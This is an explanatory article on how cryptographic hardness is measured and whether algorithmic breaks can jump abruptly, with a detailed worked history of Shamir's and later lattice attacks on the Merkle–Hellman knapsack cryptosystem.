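# Sudden cryptanalytic breaks and whether software capability can jump

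## What it means to break a cryptosystem

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret, and prove where they came from, when other people can read or alter them on the way. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat those methods. Nearly every method in use relies on a mathematical problem that looks infeasible, meaning all the world's computers together could not solve it in any useful time. Occasionally someone finds a way to solve one of these problems, as two mathematicians did in 2022 with the problem behind SIKE, a candidate for a US encryption standard.

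Cryptography is a good place to study whether one mathematical idea can move a problem from infeasible to easy, because designers publish in advance how much work they think an attack should need. The question matters for software in general because a better algorithm can run on existing machines the day after it is discovered, while better hardware has to be manufactured over years. If big algorithmic jumps are common, the abilities of software, including AI systems, could rise abruptly with no warning from chip sales.

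A break is an attack that takes clearly less work than the designers claimed, even if nobody can run it. A practical break is one that somebody can carry out. The survey *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* (Barak, 2017) notes that practitioners count any attack faster than trying every key as a weakness, and that many "broken" ciphers would still take exponential time to defeat.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

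A key is a string of bits that controls what an encryption method does. The obvious attack is to try every key, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Phones encrypt their storage this way, usually with the cipher AES, a US standard since 2001.

Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt a message with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt the message. A browser and a web shop with no earlier contact use a public-key method to agree on a symmetric key before the browser sends the card number. ML-KEM is one recent method for this. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Chrome and Safari support it, and Signal and iMessage build it into their protocols.

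With a digital signature, the private key produces a short tag for a document, and anyone can check the tag with the public key. Phones check signatures to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. A hash function uses no key and turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. Finding a collision (two different inputs with the same value) should be infeasible. Websites store hashes of passwords so that a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords.

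### Why hardness is a conjecture

These tools rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems hard. Barak gives the standard definition, which has two parts. First, some algorithm must compute the function F in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps below a fixed power of the input length. Second, any polynomial-time algorithm that is given F(r) for a random n-bit r must have a probability below 1/n^c of finding an input with that output, for every constant c, once n is large enough.

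Nobody has proved that such a function exists. A proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If P equals NP, a fast algorithm can reverse any F, since checking a guess takes one evaluation of F. The question dates from 1971 and was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI might settle it.

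Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that secure cryptography is possible. It would establish that some instances of a problem are hard, but cryptography needs random instances to be hard because users pick their keys at random. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds. In Algorithmica, P equals NP and there is essentially no cryptography. In Heuristica and Pessiland, hard problems exist, but none in a form that cryptography can use. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which suffice for symmetric encryption and signatures, but it has no public-key encryption. Cryptomania has public-key encryption as well, and online shopping relies on the unproven assumption that this is the world we live in.

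The evidence for the bet is that capable people have tried to solve these problems and failed. Cryptographers extend that evidence from one problem to many schemes with reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could break a given scheme could also solve a given problem. But Barak points out that reductions mostly do not connect the underlying problems to each other. Thirty years of failing to factor large numbers is therefore not much evidence that lattice problems are hard.

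Failed attempts to break a cryptosystem don't prove that it is secure. Barak imagines a mathematician, "Dieter Chor", who publishes a fast factoring algorithm in December 1977, a few months after the public first heard of RSA, the encryption scheme that depends on factoring being hard. Scientists would probably have decided that public-key encryption was too good to be true, and treated every later proposal as insecure until proven otherwise. No one has since proved that such an algorithm is impossible. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering in July 2026 that too few people have ever worked on the underlying problems, even RSA's, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

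### Flaws in the mathematics and flaws in the program

A scheme with sound mathematics can still fail through careless programming. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which sometimes contained private keys. The bug did not involve the mathematics of RSA, and a patch fixed it. A mathematical flaw, by contrast, affects every correct implementation at once. Fixing it requires longer keys or a different scheme, which means changing both ends of every connection.

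Some systems fail because their settings are poor, even though the mathematics is sound. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) recall that the FREAK and Logjam attacks depended on widespread support for "export-grade" 512-bit keys, a deliberately weakened option that software kept for compatibility. In 2018 they also bought a network switch, list price $2,000, that shipped with a 768-bit RSA key, although academics had factored a number of that size in 2009. These failures required no new ideas, so they have no bearing on whether algorithms can jump. They do affect how people should respond to a possible jump. After a new theoretical attack on lattices in late 2026, Ryan advised users to change nothing for the moment, because a mistake made while hurriedly replacing keys was the greater danger.

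### How running time grows

Cryptographers sort algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. The table gives one example of each class, with constant factors ignored.

| Class | Example | Steps at n = 1,024 | Steps at n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | 2³⁰ | 2⁶⁰ |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| Subexponential | 2^√n | 2³² | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
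| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ |

A processor core that performs 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) steps a second finishes the first entry in one second and the subexponential entry at n = 1,024 in four seconds. It would need about 37 trillion years to perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

The middle rows are out of order at n = 1,024 because the quasi-polynomial algorithm, although it belongs to the faster class, only overtakes the subexponential one beyond n = 65,536. This is the difference between asymptotic complexity, how the work grows as keys become arbitrarily large, and concrete complexity, the work against a key of a size people use. An algorithm can be asymptotically faster than its rivals and still be useless in practice. Computer scientists call it galactic if it is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur.

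Factoring sits between polynomial and exponential, and so does the discrete logarithm problem: given a prime p, a base g and the remainder of gˣ on division by p, find x. The security of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, an early and still common way to agree on a key, depends on that second problem. Number theorists describe such running times with L-notation:

L(α, c) = exp( (c + o(1)) · (ln N)^α · (ln ln N)^(1−α) )

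Here N is the number to factor (for discrete logarithms, p takes its place), and o(1) is a quantity that approaches zero as N grows. The exponent α determines where the expression falls between polynomial and exponential in the number of digits, from essentially (ln N)^c at α = 0 to essentially N^c at α = 1. The best known classical method for large numbers, the number field sieve, has α = 1/3 and c = (64/9)^(1/3), about 1.92, for both problems.

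Without the o(1), the formula gives about 2¹³⁹ steps for a 3,072-bit N and about 2¹⁸⁵ for a 6,144-bit N. Doubling the key length adds 46 to the exponent, whereas against an exponential attack it would double the exponent. That is why RSA keys are so long. These figures are rough, though. The accepted estimate for 3,072 bits is 2¹²⁸, and Boudot and colleagues warn that the o(1) easily hides any speedup that is polynomial in log N. When they solved both problems at 795 bits with the same software and hardware, the discrete logarithm took about three times as much computation as the factoring, although the formula is the same for both.

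### Lattices and short vectors

Many of the newer public-key schemes use lattices. In two dimensions, a lattice can be drawn as an endless, regular pattern of dots, often slanted, with one dot marked as the origin. Two arrows from the origin form a basis if adding whole-number multiples of them reaches every dot and nothing else. Each lattice has infinitely many bases. The arrows (3, 1) and (−1, 2) make a good basis because they are short and nearly at right angles. The arrows (8, 19) and (3, 8) generate the same dots, but they are long and point in almost the same direction.

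The shortest-vector problem is to find the nonzero lattice point nearest the origin, given a basis that may be as unhelpful as (8, 19) and (3, 8). In two dimensions, repeated subtraction finds it. Subtracting (3, 8) twice from (8, 19) leaves (2, 3), and subtracting (2, 3) twice from (3, 8) leaves (−1, 2), which is the answer. In several hundred dimensions, this kind of subtraction gets stuck at vectors that are much too long, and the best general algorithms known take exponential time. A designer can therefore publish a bad basis and keep a good one secret.

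ML-KEM hides its secret in a related problem, learning with errors. The attacker sees many pairs (a, b), where a is a random list of numbers and b is the product of a with a secret list s, plus a small random error, all modulo some number q. Without the errors, school algebra would recover s. With them, each step that combines equations also adds their errors together, until the total error is too large to recover s this way. Oded Regev, who introduced the problem, proved that a fast way to solve it would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice, including the hardest ones.

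A general lattice in n dimensions takes about n² numbers to write down, so practical schemes use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry cuts this to about n. The best practical attacks ignore this symmetry. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the symmetry and runs in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking the smallest standard keys this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. This makes the algorithm galactic, meaning asymptotically fast but impractical. Anthropic reported no faster attack on mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices.

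### Why public-key schemes are more exposed

The output of a symmetric cipher only has to look random to anyone without the key. Designers combine simple operations that provide nonlinearity and spread the influence of every bit, then repeat the combination over several rounds. AES uses 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. Designers can add rounds for a larger safety margin. Barak remarks that designing a secure cipher becomes much easier if the cipher can be a hundred times slower.

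Public-key encryption needs a function that anyone can compute but only someone who holds a secret, called the trapdoor, can reverse. All known ways to build a trapdoor rely on problems with a good deal of mathematical structure, and a clever attack can exploit that structure.

In the 1970s Ralph Merkle tried to build a key exchange from a one-way function alone. In his scheme the receiver picks √n secret points out of n and publishes the function's value at each. The sender tries random points until one matches a published value, which takes about √n attempts, and that point becomes the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees which value matched but has to search all n points to reverse it. The attacker's work is therefore the square of the honest work, and Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no scheme using an idealised one-way function as a black box can do better. This gives little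 protection, because if the honest parties compute for one second at 2³⁰ steps per second, the attacker needs 2⁶⁰ steps, or about thirty hours on ten thousand cores.

In practice, public-key cryptography relies on two well-studied families of problems, one based on factoring and discrete logarithms and the other on lattices and error-correcting codes. A single good idea can therefore threaten many schemes at once. Symmetric designs can also be broken (cryptanalysts broke the hash function MD5, which has no trapdoor), but they depend much less on any one problem.

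Two results from July 2026 are consistent with this, though two cases are weak evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that its researchers found with an AI model, one on HAWK, a proposed lattice signature scheme, and one on a reduced-round version of AES. According to Green, the HAWK attack used well-known tools and roughly halved the exponent in the amount of computation needed, and the AES attack improved on a 2013 attack against seven rounds by a modest constant factor.

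An attack can do harm without running in polynomial time. Barak estimates that even a subexponential attack on lattices could force designers to square the size of their public keys, or worse. A protocol designed for thousand-bit keys would have to be changed to accept million-bit ones.

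## Measuring the size of a break

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. A scheme with 80 bits of security takes about 2⁸⁰ steps to break. An ideal cipher with an n-bit key has n bits of security, because an attacker can do no better than try the keys one by one. A new attack removes one bit if it halves the work and about ten bits if it is a thousand times faster.

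The logarithm makes it possible to compare very different problems. 128-bit AES and 3,072-bit RSA both offer about 128 bits of security, although the attacker searches for a key in one case and factors a number in the other. A logarithmic scale also matches the way hardware improves. Computing power per dollar has grown by a roughly constant factor each year for decades, so each bit that an attack removes saves roughly the same number of years of waiting for cheaper machines.

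### Converting bits into years

Suppose the designers of a scheme claim 128 bits of security, and someone publishes an attack that takes 2⁶⁰ steps. The loss is 68 bits. Ten thousand cores that can run 2⁶⁰ steps in thirty hours would need about 10¹⁸ years to run 2¹²⁸.

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, an attacker with a fixed budget and the old method would have to wait 68 × 2 = 136 years for hardware to provide the same saving. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, for which several values are defensible. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (1999), assumed 18 months, while noting that some people found this too optimistic and others too pessimistic. They also assumed that budgets double every ten years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Its *Trends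 in GPU price-performance* gives 2.46 years for graphics processors in general.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Value of 68 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, with budgets also doubling every ten years | 1.3 years | 89 years |
| 18 months, fixed budget | 1.5 years | 102 years |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 116 years |
| Round figure | 2 years | 136 years |
| Graphics processors in general | 2.46 years | 167 years |

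These figures restate a ratio in familiar units and do not predict when the old attack would have become feasible, since no hardware trend is likely to last a century.

The number of bits lost doesn't show whether anyone can run the attack. A scheme that falls from 256 bits of security to 188 has lost 68, but breaking it is still far out of reach. Describing a break therefore takes two numbers, the bits lost and the bits left. If the attack changes how the work grows with key length, both numbers depend on the key length. For example, an attack that halves the exponent removes 64 bits from a 128-bit scheme and 128 bits from a 256-bit one.

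### What counts as a step

The number of steps in an attack depends on the unit used to count them. DES, the US standard cipher before AES, has 56-bit keys, so trying every key takes 2⁵⁶ trials. Lenstra and Verheul put the effort of breaking it at 500,000 MIPS years. One MIPS year is the computation performed in a year by a VAX 780, an early computer rated at about a million instructions a second. The total is roughly 2⁶⁴ instructions, because each trial takes a couple of hundred. The same attack therefore measures 56 bits when counted in trials and 64 bits when counted in instructions. That 8-bit difference equals sixteen years of hardware progress if computing power doubles every two years.

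Counting only an attack's steps leaves out memory, which can limit an attack more than computation does. An attack of 2⁶⁰ steps that must also store 2⁶⁰ bytes needs more than a million terabytes of memory, whereas plain key search needs almost none. Fetching data from a store that size is also much slower than doing arithmetic inside a processor. Lenstra and Verheul applied their 18-month assumption to memory as well as computing power.

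Some attacks need messages that the victim has encrypted or signed. If an attack needs 2⁶⁰ of them and the victim's server produces a million a second, the attacker has to wait more than 36,000 years, no matter how fast the attacker's own computers are.

Quantum steps are even harder to compare with classical ones. A quantum computer could search 2¹²⁸ keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but each step would probably be far slower and more expensive than a classical one. Splitting a quantum search among many machines also saves much less time than splitting a classical search. And since quantum computers have no long price record, we have no doubling time for converting a quantum attack's gain into years of hardware progress.

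### Attacks that sometimes fail

An attack that takes T steps and succeeds with probability ε has to run about 1/ε times before success becomes likely, for a total of T/ε steps. The conventional definition of bit security is therefore the smallest value of log₂(T/ε) over all attacks, as Lee explains in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024). Trying every n-bit key (T = 2ⁿ, ε = 1) and guessing one key at random (T = 1, ε = 2⁻ⁿ) both give n bits. An attack that takes 2⁴⁰ steps and succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts gives 60 bits.

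The definition works for search problems, where the attacker has to find a secret, but not for decision problems, where the attacker only has to say which of two cases holds. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string, and the attacker has to tell that string from a truly random one. Guessing already succeeds half the time, so cryptographers set ε to the margin above one half. For every generator with an n-bit seed, there is a very fast test with a margin of about 2^(−n/2), though perhaps nobody knows how to find it. So under the conventional definition, a generator with a 128-bit seed can't have much more than 64 bits of security, even if the fastest way to recover the seed is to try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

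Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, repaired this by measuring how much the attacker learns. They allow the attacker to answer "don't know". Let X be the secret. Let Y equal X when the attacker answers correctly, a random wrong value when the attacker answers incorrectly, and "don't know" when the attacker declines. Then:

advantage = I(X; Y) / H(X)

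bit security = the minimum, over all attackers, of log₂(T / advantage)

H(X) is the entropy of the secret, the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits. I(X; Y) is the mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty Y removes. If the attacker answers with probability α and a fraction β of the answers are right, the advantage for a long secret is about αβ, the ordinary probability of success. For a one-bit secret, it is about α(2β − 1)², up to a constant factor.

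The margin is squared because it takes about 1/δ² tosses to detect a bias of δ in a coin. A margin of about 2⁻⁶⁴ squares to about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the generator is again rated at 128 bits of security.

Cryptographers have not settled on this definition. Lee objects that Y is a hypothetical quantity with no intuitive meaning, and that the definition does not cover the standard test for forged signatures. Lee proposes measuring the total work an attacker does, over repeated attempts, before an observer who sees only wins and losses can tell the attacker from a dummy that learns nothing. The dispute matters little for the most damaging breaks, those that recover a key, because key recovery is a search problem and Micciancio and Walter's definition agrees with the conventional one for search problems.

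### Years of progress at the old rate

A loss in bits measures how much work an attack saves. Whether the attack was surprising depends on how fast attacks had been improving before it. The research group AI Impacts devised a general measure that compares a technological advance with the earlier rate of progress, because it wanted to know whether progress in AI is likely to be abrupt.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) compares each new record with the trend before it. The researchers decide whether the earlier records follow a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculate the average rate of progress. They then divide the new gain by that rate and subtract the years since the last record. In their example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new record of 800 is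 a gain of 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at that rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth ten to a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth more. It also calls a discontinuity robust if the researcher judges that the new record clearly departs from a well-established trend. Many jumps don't qualify as robust because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to support any one trend line.

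The group examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, in 20 of the trends. The 88 came from 63 events, because one event can cause discontinuities in several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, classifies ten of the events as large and robust, five as moderate and robust, and 48 as less clear. The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor both followed recent discoveries in basic science, so they are the cases on the list most like an advance that follows a new mathematical idea.

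These counts don't measure how common discontinuities are, because AI Impacts went looking for them. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, an image search for abrupt graphs, and a public bounty that paid $50 to $500 for a good example. It then favoured cases with easily found data. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity, and AI Impacts treats that share as an upper bound for technology in general.

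Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selected sample of fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve seemed to have had a big discontinuity, and Sempere guessed that about four of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust. The classification is a weakness, though, because it rested mostly on reading encyclopedia entries.

None of the 38 trends involves cryptography, and neither do any of the candidates in AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020), a list of suggestions that the group had not fully investigated. The list includes several algorithms, among them the fast Fourier transform and the simplex method for linear programming, but the group had not looked into either of those two. The group finished investigating two AI-related trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and found no discontinuity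 of more than ten years in either, though the image-recognition result rests on only two years of earlier data. The investigation therefore offers very little direct evidence about algorithms and none about attacks on cryptography.

### Where the two measures disagree

Suppose earlier attacks had lowered the invented scheme from 128 bits to 120 over sixteen years, or half a bit a year. The attack of 2⁶⁰ steps arrives one year after the last of them and removes another 60 bits. That is equal to 120 years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts' method gives a discontinuity of 119 years. If the earlier attacks had only reached 126 bits, the new one would remove 66 bits, just a tenth more. But at the old rate of an eighth of a bit a year, that would be equal to 528 years of progress, giving a discontinuity of 527 years. Slower earlier progress makes the measured jump larger, even though the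 new attack takes 2⁶⁰ steps in both cases.

The same thing happens in AI Impacts' own data. The Eiffel Tower was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, but the group puts the jump at around 10,000 years because record heights had hardly changed since the pyramids. For the same reason, the group did not judge the discontinuity robust. Nuclear weapons released over two thousand times as much energy for their weight as earlier explosives, about eleven doublings, yet that jump comes to roughly 7,000 years.

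The choice of scale can matter even more. Suppose the first attack on a scheme takes ten years to find and halves the work, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁷, and a later attack cuts it to 2⁶⁰. Measured in steps, the old rate is 2¹²⁷ per decade, and the later attack removes nearly all the steps that remain, which equals only ten years of progress at that rate. Measured in bits, the old rate is one per decade, so the fall from 127 to 60 equals 670 years of progress. The choice of trend has a similar effect for the Great Eastern. By Grace's account, the ship was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve that fits the growth of earlier warships.

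Only one of the measures depends on the time since the last advance. AI Impacts subtracts the years that passed from the years' worth of progress made, so a century's worth of progress after a century without any is not a discontinuity. The loss in bits is the same whether the attack comes after one year or forty.

If nobody had improved on the designers' estimate, the old rate is zero and the division is undefined. AI Impacts discusses a similar difficulty in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which on this measure is "infinitely many years of progress in one step". The group excludes such cases, and it usually excludes any record with fewer than two predecessors. Under those rules, a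 new scheme broken by the first serious attack would not be counted, however many bits it lost.

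## The Merkle–Hellman knapsack break

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first two public-key encryption schemes in 1978. The other was RSA. Adi Shamir, one of RSA's three inventors, found a fast attack on the basic version of the Merkle–Hellman scheme in April 1982, and by the end of 1984 cryptanalysts had broken its main variants too.

The scheme relies on the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance would prove that P equals NP. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalls picking the knapsack problem from a textbook chapter on NP-complete problems while looking for one-way functions. Merkle then found a way to build a trapdoor into it.

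### The subset-sum problem

Cryptographers use the simplest version of the knapsack problem, subset sum, where the task is to find a selection from a list of n positive whole numbers that adds up to a given target. There are 2ⁿ selections to try. A better method splits the list in half, computes all the sums that each half can make (about 2^(n/2) of them), sorts them, and looks for a pair, one from each half, that adds up to the target. In his survey *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, from around 1990, Odlyzko still called this the fastest known algorithm for the general problem. With 100 numbers it takes about 2⁵⁰ steps and a similar amount of storage, which is why 100 seemed a reasonable length for a key.

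Some lists are easy, though. In a superincreasing list, such as 2, 7, 11, 21, 42, 89, 180, 354, each number is larger than the sum of all the numbers before it. Suppose the target is 583. The selection must include 354, because the other seven numbers add up to only 352. That leaves 229, so the selection must also include 180, because the smaller numbers add up to only 172. The remaining 49 is too small for 89, but the selection must include 42, and the final 7 is on the list.

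### Hiding an easy list

The receiver keeps a superincreasing list secret and publishes a scrambled version. To scramble it, the receiver picks a modulus larger than the sum of the list (here 881, since the sum is 706) and a multiplier that has no common factor with the modulus (here 588). Each public number is the remainder when 588 times the secret number is divided by 881. For example, the secret number 7 becomes 592, because 7 × 588 = 4,116, which leaves a remainder of 592.

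| Secret list | 2 | 7 | 11 | 21 | 42 | 89 | 180 | 354 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list | 295 | 592 | 301 | 14 | 28 | 353 | 120 | 236 |
| Letter K in ASCII | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To send the letter K, the sender adds the public numbers above the ones: 592 + 28 + 120 + 236 = 976. An eavesdropper has to find which public numbers add up to 976, and the public list is not superincreasing. The receiver multiplies 976 by 442, which reverses the scrambling because 588 × 442 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 881. Dividing the receiver's product by 881 leaves 583, which the receiver knows how to split into 7, 42, 180 and 354.

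Merkle and Hellman recommended 100 secret numbers of 100 to 199 bits and a 202-bit modulus, and they shuffled the public list. Odlyzko estimated that with about 100 numbers, the scheme could run more than a hundred times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus.

### Shamir's attack

An attacker can decrypt messages with any multiplier and modulus that turn the public list into a superincreasing list whose sum is below the modulus, even if they differ from the receiver's own. Multiplying by 443 modulo 883 turns the public list above into 1, 5, 10, 21, 42, 88, 180, 354. It turns 976 into 581, which is 5 + 42 + 180 + 354, so the ones are in the same four positions. Only the ratio of multiplier to modulus matters, and any fraction between 0.501695 and 0.501703 would work. Both 442/881 and 443/883 are about 0.50170.

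The public list reveals roughly where that ratio lies. Let U be the receiver's decryption multiplier (442) and M the modulus (881). Multiplying a public number a by U gives the secret number b plus some whole multiple k of M. So aU − kM = b, and dividing by aM gives:

U/M − k/a = b/(aM)

If b is small, k/a is almost equal to U/M. In the example, the three smallest secret numbers give k/a values of 148/295 (0.50169), 297/592 (0.50169) and 151/301 (0.50166).

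The attacker knows a but not k. However, the fractions that belong to the smallest secret numbers must also be nearly equal to each other, which is very unusual. At the recommended size, k₂a₁ and k₁a₂ are each about 400 bits long, but their difference is only about 100 bits long. Five public numbers give four such conditions, and usually only one set of k values meets them all.

Integer programming is the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It is NP-complete in general, but Hendrik Lenstra had recently found an algorithm that takes polynomial time for any fixed number of unknowns. Lenstra illustrates it in *Integer Programming and Cryptography* with the question of whether a triangle drawn on a grid contains a grid point. Long, thin triangles are difficult because they can pass close to many points without containing any. The algorithm stretches the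 picture until the triangle is equilateral, which slants the grid, and then finds a good basis for the slanted grid. If the triangle is large compared with the grid's spacing, it must contain a point. If it is smaller, it crosses at most three of the grid's parallel lines, and the algorithm checks each one. With more unknowns, the same step leads to a limited number of problems with one fewer unknown each.

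Because of the shuffling, the attacker doesn't know which public numbers correspond to the smallest secret ones, and has to try every choice of five. There are on the order of n⁵ choices, so the attack still runs in polynomial time. Lagarias proved in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem* that the attack fails on at most a fraction c/n of keys, where c depends on how much longer the encrypted message is than the original.

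In practice, continued fractions, a much simpler tool, could replace Lenstra's algorithm for the recommended settings. Odlyzko realised they might work when he heard of the attack. According to him, the attack lets an outsider read messages about as fast as the receiver can. O'Reilly's *Cryptanalysis of the Merkle–Hellman Knapsack System* mentions a lecture in which a program running on an Apple computer illustrated the technique.

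### What Shamir did not solve

*Scientific American* reported in August 1982 that Shamir had shown how to solve the knapsack problem rapidly. Lenstra published a correction, since Shamir had solved only instances with a hidden superincreasing list. The integer-programming algorithm is useless for the general problem, because every number on the list adds an unknown, which makes the algorithm slower than trying all 2ⁿ selections.

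*Scientific American* had confused two kinds of attack. *Division algorithms for the fixed weight subset sum problem* (2012) distinguishes key attacks, which recover an easy list from the public one, from message attacks, which solve the subset-sum instance directly. Shamir's key attack defeated the disguise but left the general subset-sum problem as hard as before. NP-completeness could not have ruled this out, because Merkle–Hellman keys are a tiny and unusual subset of all instances.

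### The LLL algorithm and low-density attacks

Message attacks soon made progress as well, because some instances of subset sum are easy even if they hide no structure. What matters is the density of the list:

d = n / log₂(largest number on the list)

At low density the numbers are long, so few selections come near the target by accident. Lagarias and Odlyzko, in *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems*, used this to turn subset sum into a search for a short vector in a lattice. For the letter K, the lattice has nine basis vectors. The first is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −295), the second is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −592), and so on through the public list. The ninth has eight zeros followed by 976. Adding the second, fifth, seventh, eighth and ninth gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The last entry is zero because the selected numbers add up to 976, and the other entries are the bits of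 the message. This vector has length 2, while most combinations of the basis vectors have a large number in the last place.

To look for it, Lagarias and Odlyzko used the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. LLL extends the repeated subtraction that solves the two-dimensional problem:

1. Subtract whole multiples of the earlier basis vectors from each later one, so that as little as possible of it points in their directions.
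2. Compare each vector with the next, counting only the parts at right angles to all the vectors before the pair. If the second part's squared length is less than three quarters of the first's, swap the two vectors and return to step 1.
3. Stop when no pair needs swapping.

The three-quarters rule ensures that every swap makes measurable progress, which keeps the number of swaps polynomial. In n dimensions, the first vector of the final basis is at most 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice. This guarantee is weak (a factor of 2⁵⁰ in 101 dimensions), but LLL usually does far better.

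The results therefore depend on how well the attacker's method finds short vectors. Each threshold below applies to almost all lists.

| Density | Length of the numbers if n = 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1/n | More than about 10,000 bits | LLL provably finds the solution |
| Below 0.6463 | More than 155 bits | Solvable if the attacker can find shortest vectors |
| Below 0.9408 | More than 106 bits | Solvable on the same condition, with a better lattice |
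| Above 1 | Less than 100 bits | Two messages may have the same sum |

In 1992, Coster, Joux and colleagues raised the density threshold from 0.6463 to 0.9408 in *Improved Low-Density Subset Sum Algorithms*. One way to do this is to shift the lattice so that the message's zeros and ones become −½ and +½, which shortens the target vector.

Merkle and Hellman's recommended keys have a density of about 0.5, well below both thresholds. But finding the shortest vector in 101 dimensions was difficult. In Lagarias and Odlyzko's tests, with 50 numbers of 100 bits each, the method solved two problems out of three within five attempts, and the runs took around 14 minutes on a Cray-1 supercomputer. *Knapsack cryptosystems built on NP-hard instance* (2008) recommends at least 300 numbers to make such attacks infeasible. So subset sum remained hard in general, but a designer can rely on that only with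 long lists of high density.

### The repairs

Merkle and Hellman had suggested a stronger version in their original paper that scrambles the list several times, with a new modulus and multiplier each time. Kolata (1982) reported in *Knapsack Code Broken* that, after Shamir's attack, Hellman told users of the basic scheme to switch to this version and advised anyone considering a variant to wait at least a year. Ernest Brickell broke the iterated scheme in 1984. Extra rounds of multiplication make the unusually close fractions harder to exploit but don't remove all of them.

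Shamir and Ronald Graham had independently proposed another repair in the 1970s. They placed random bits above the superincreasing part of each secret number, so that none of the numbers was small. *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* (Odlyzko, 1984) reports that this version had also been broken by July 1984, and adds attacks on some multiplicative knapsacks and on a fast signature scheme of Shamir's.

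Chor and Rivest (1985) abandoned superincreasing lists in *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem*. Their public numbers are disguised discrete logarithms in a finite field. In a field with 197²⁴ elements, for example, the sender adds 24 of the 197 public numbers, with repeats allowed. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying, so the receiver can convert the sum into a product of 24 simple polynomials and factor it. The density is about 1.08, too high for the low-density attacks. Serge Vaudenay broke the scheme at CRYPTO '98, about fourteen years after Chor and Rivest first presented it.

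Even then, some designers kept using the original disguise, which hid a superincreasing list behind modular multiplication. *Cryptanalysis of a Public-key Cryptosystem Using Lattice Basis Reduction Algorithm* (2012) used LLL to break a newer knapsack scheme of this kind.

### How abrupt the break was

The basic scheme with 100 numbers had about 50 bits of security, so it could not lose more than that. If computing power doubles every two years, 50 bits correspond to a century of growth in computing power. The attack also made the work of breaking the scheme grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the list, so longer keys could not restore its security. For a list of 200 numbers, the potential loss was about 100 bits. AI Impacts' measure is undefined here because Odlyzko's survey describes no earlier attack that had reduced the work needed to break the full scheme.

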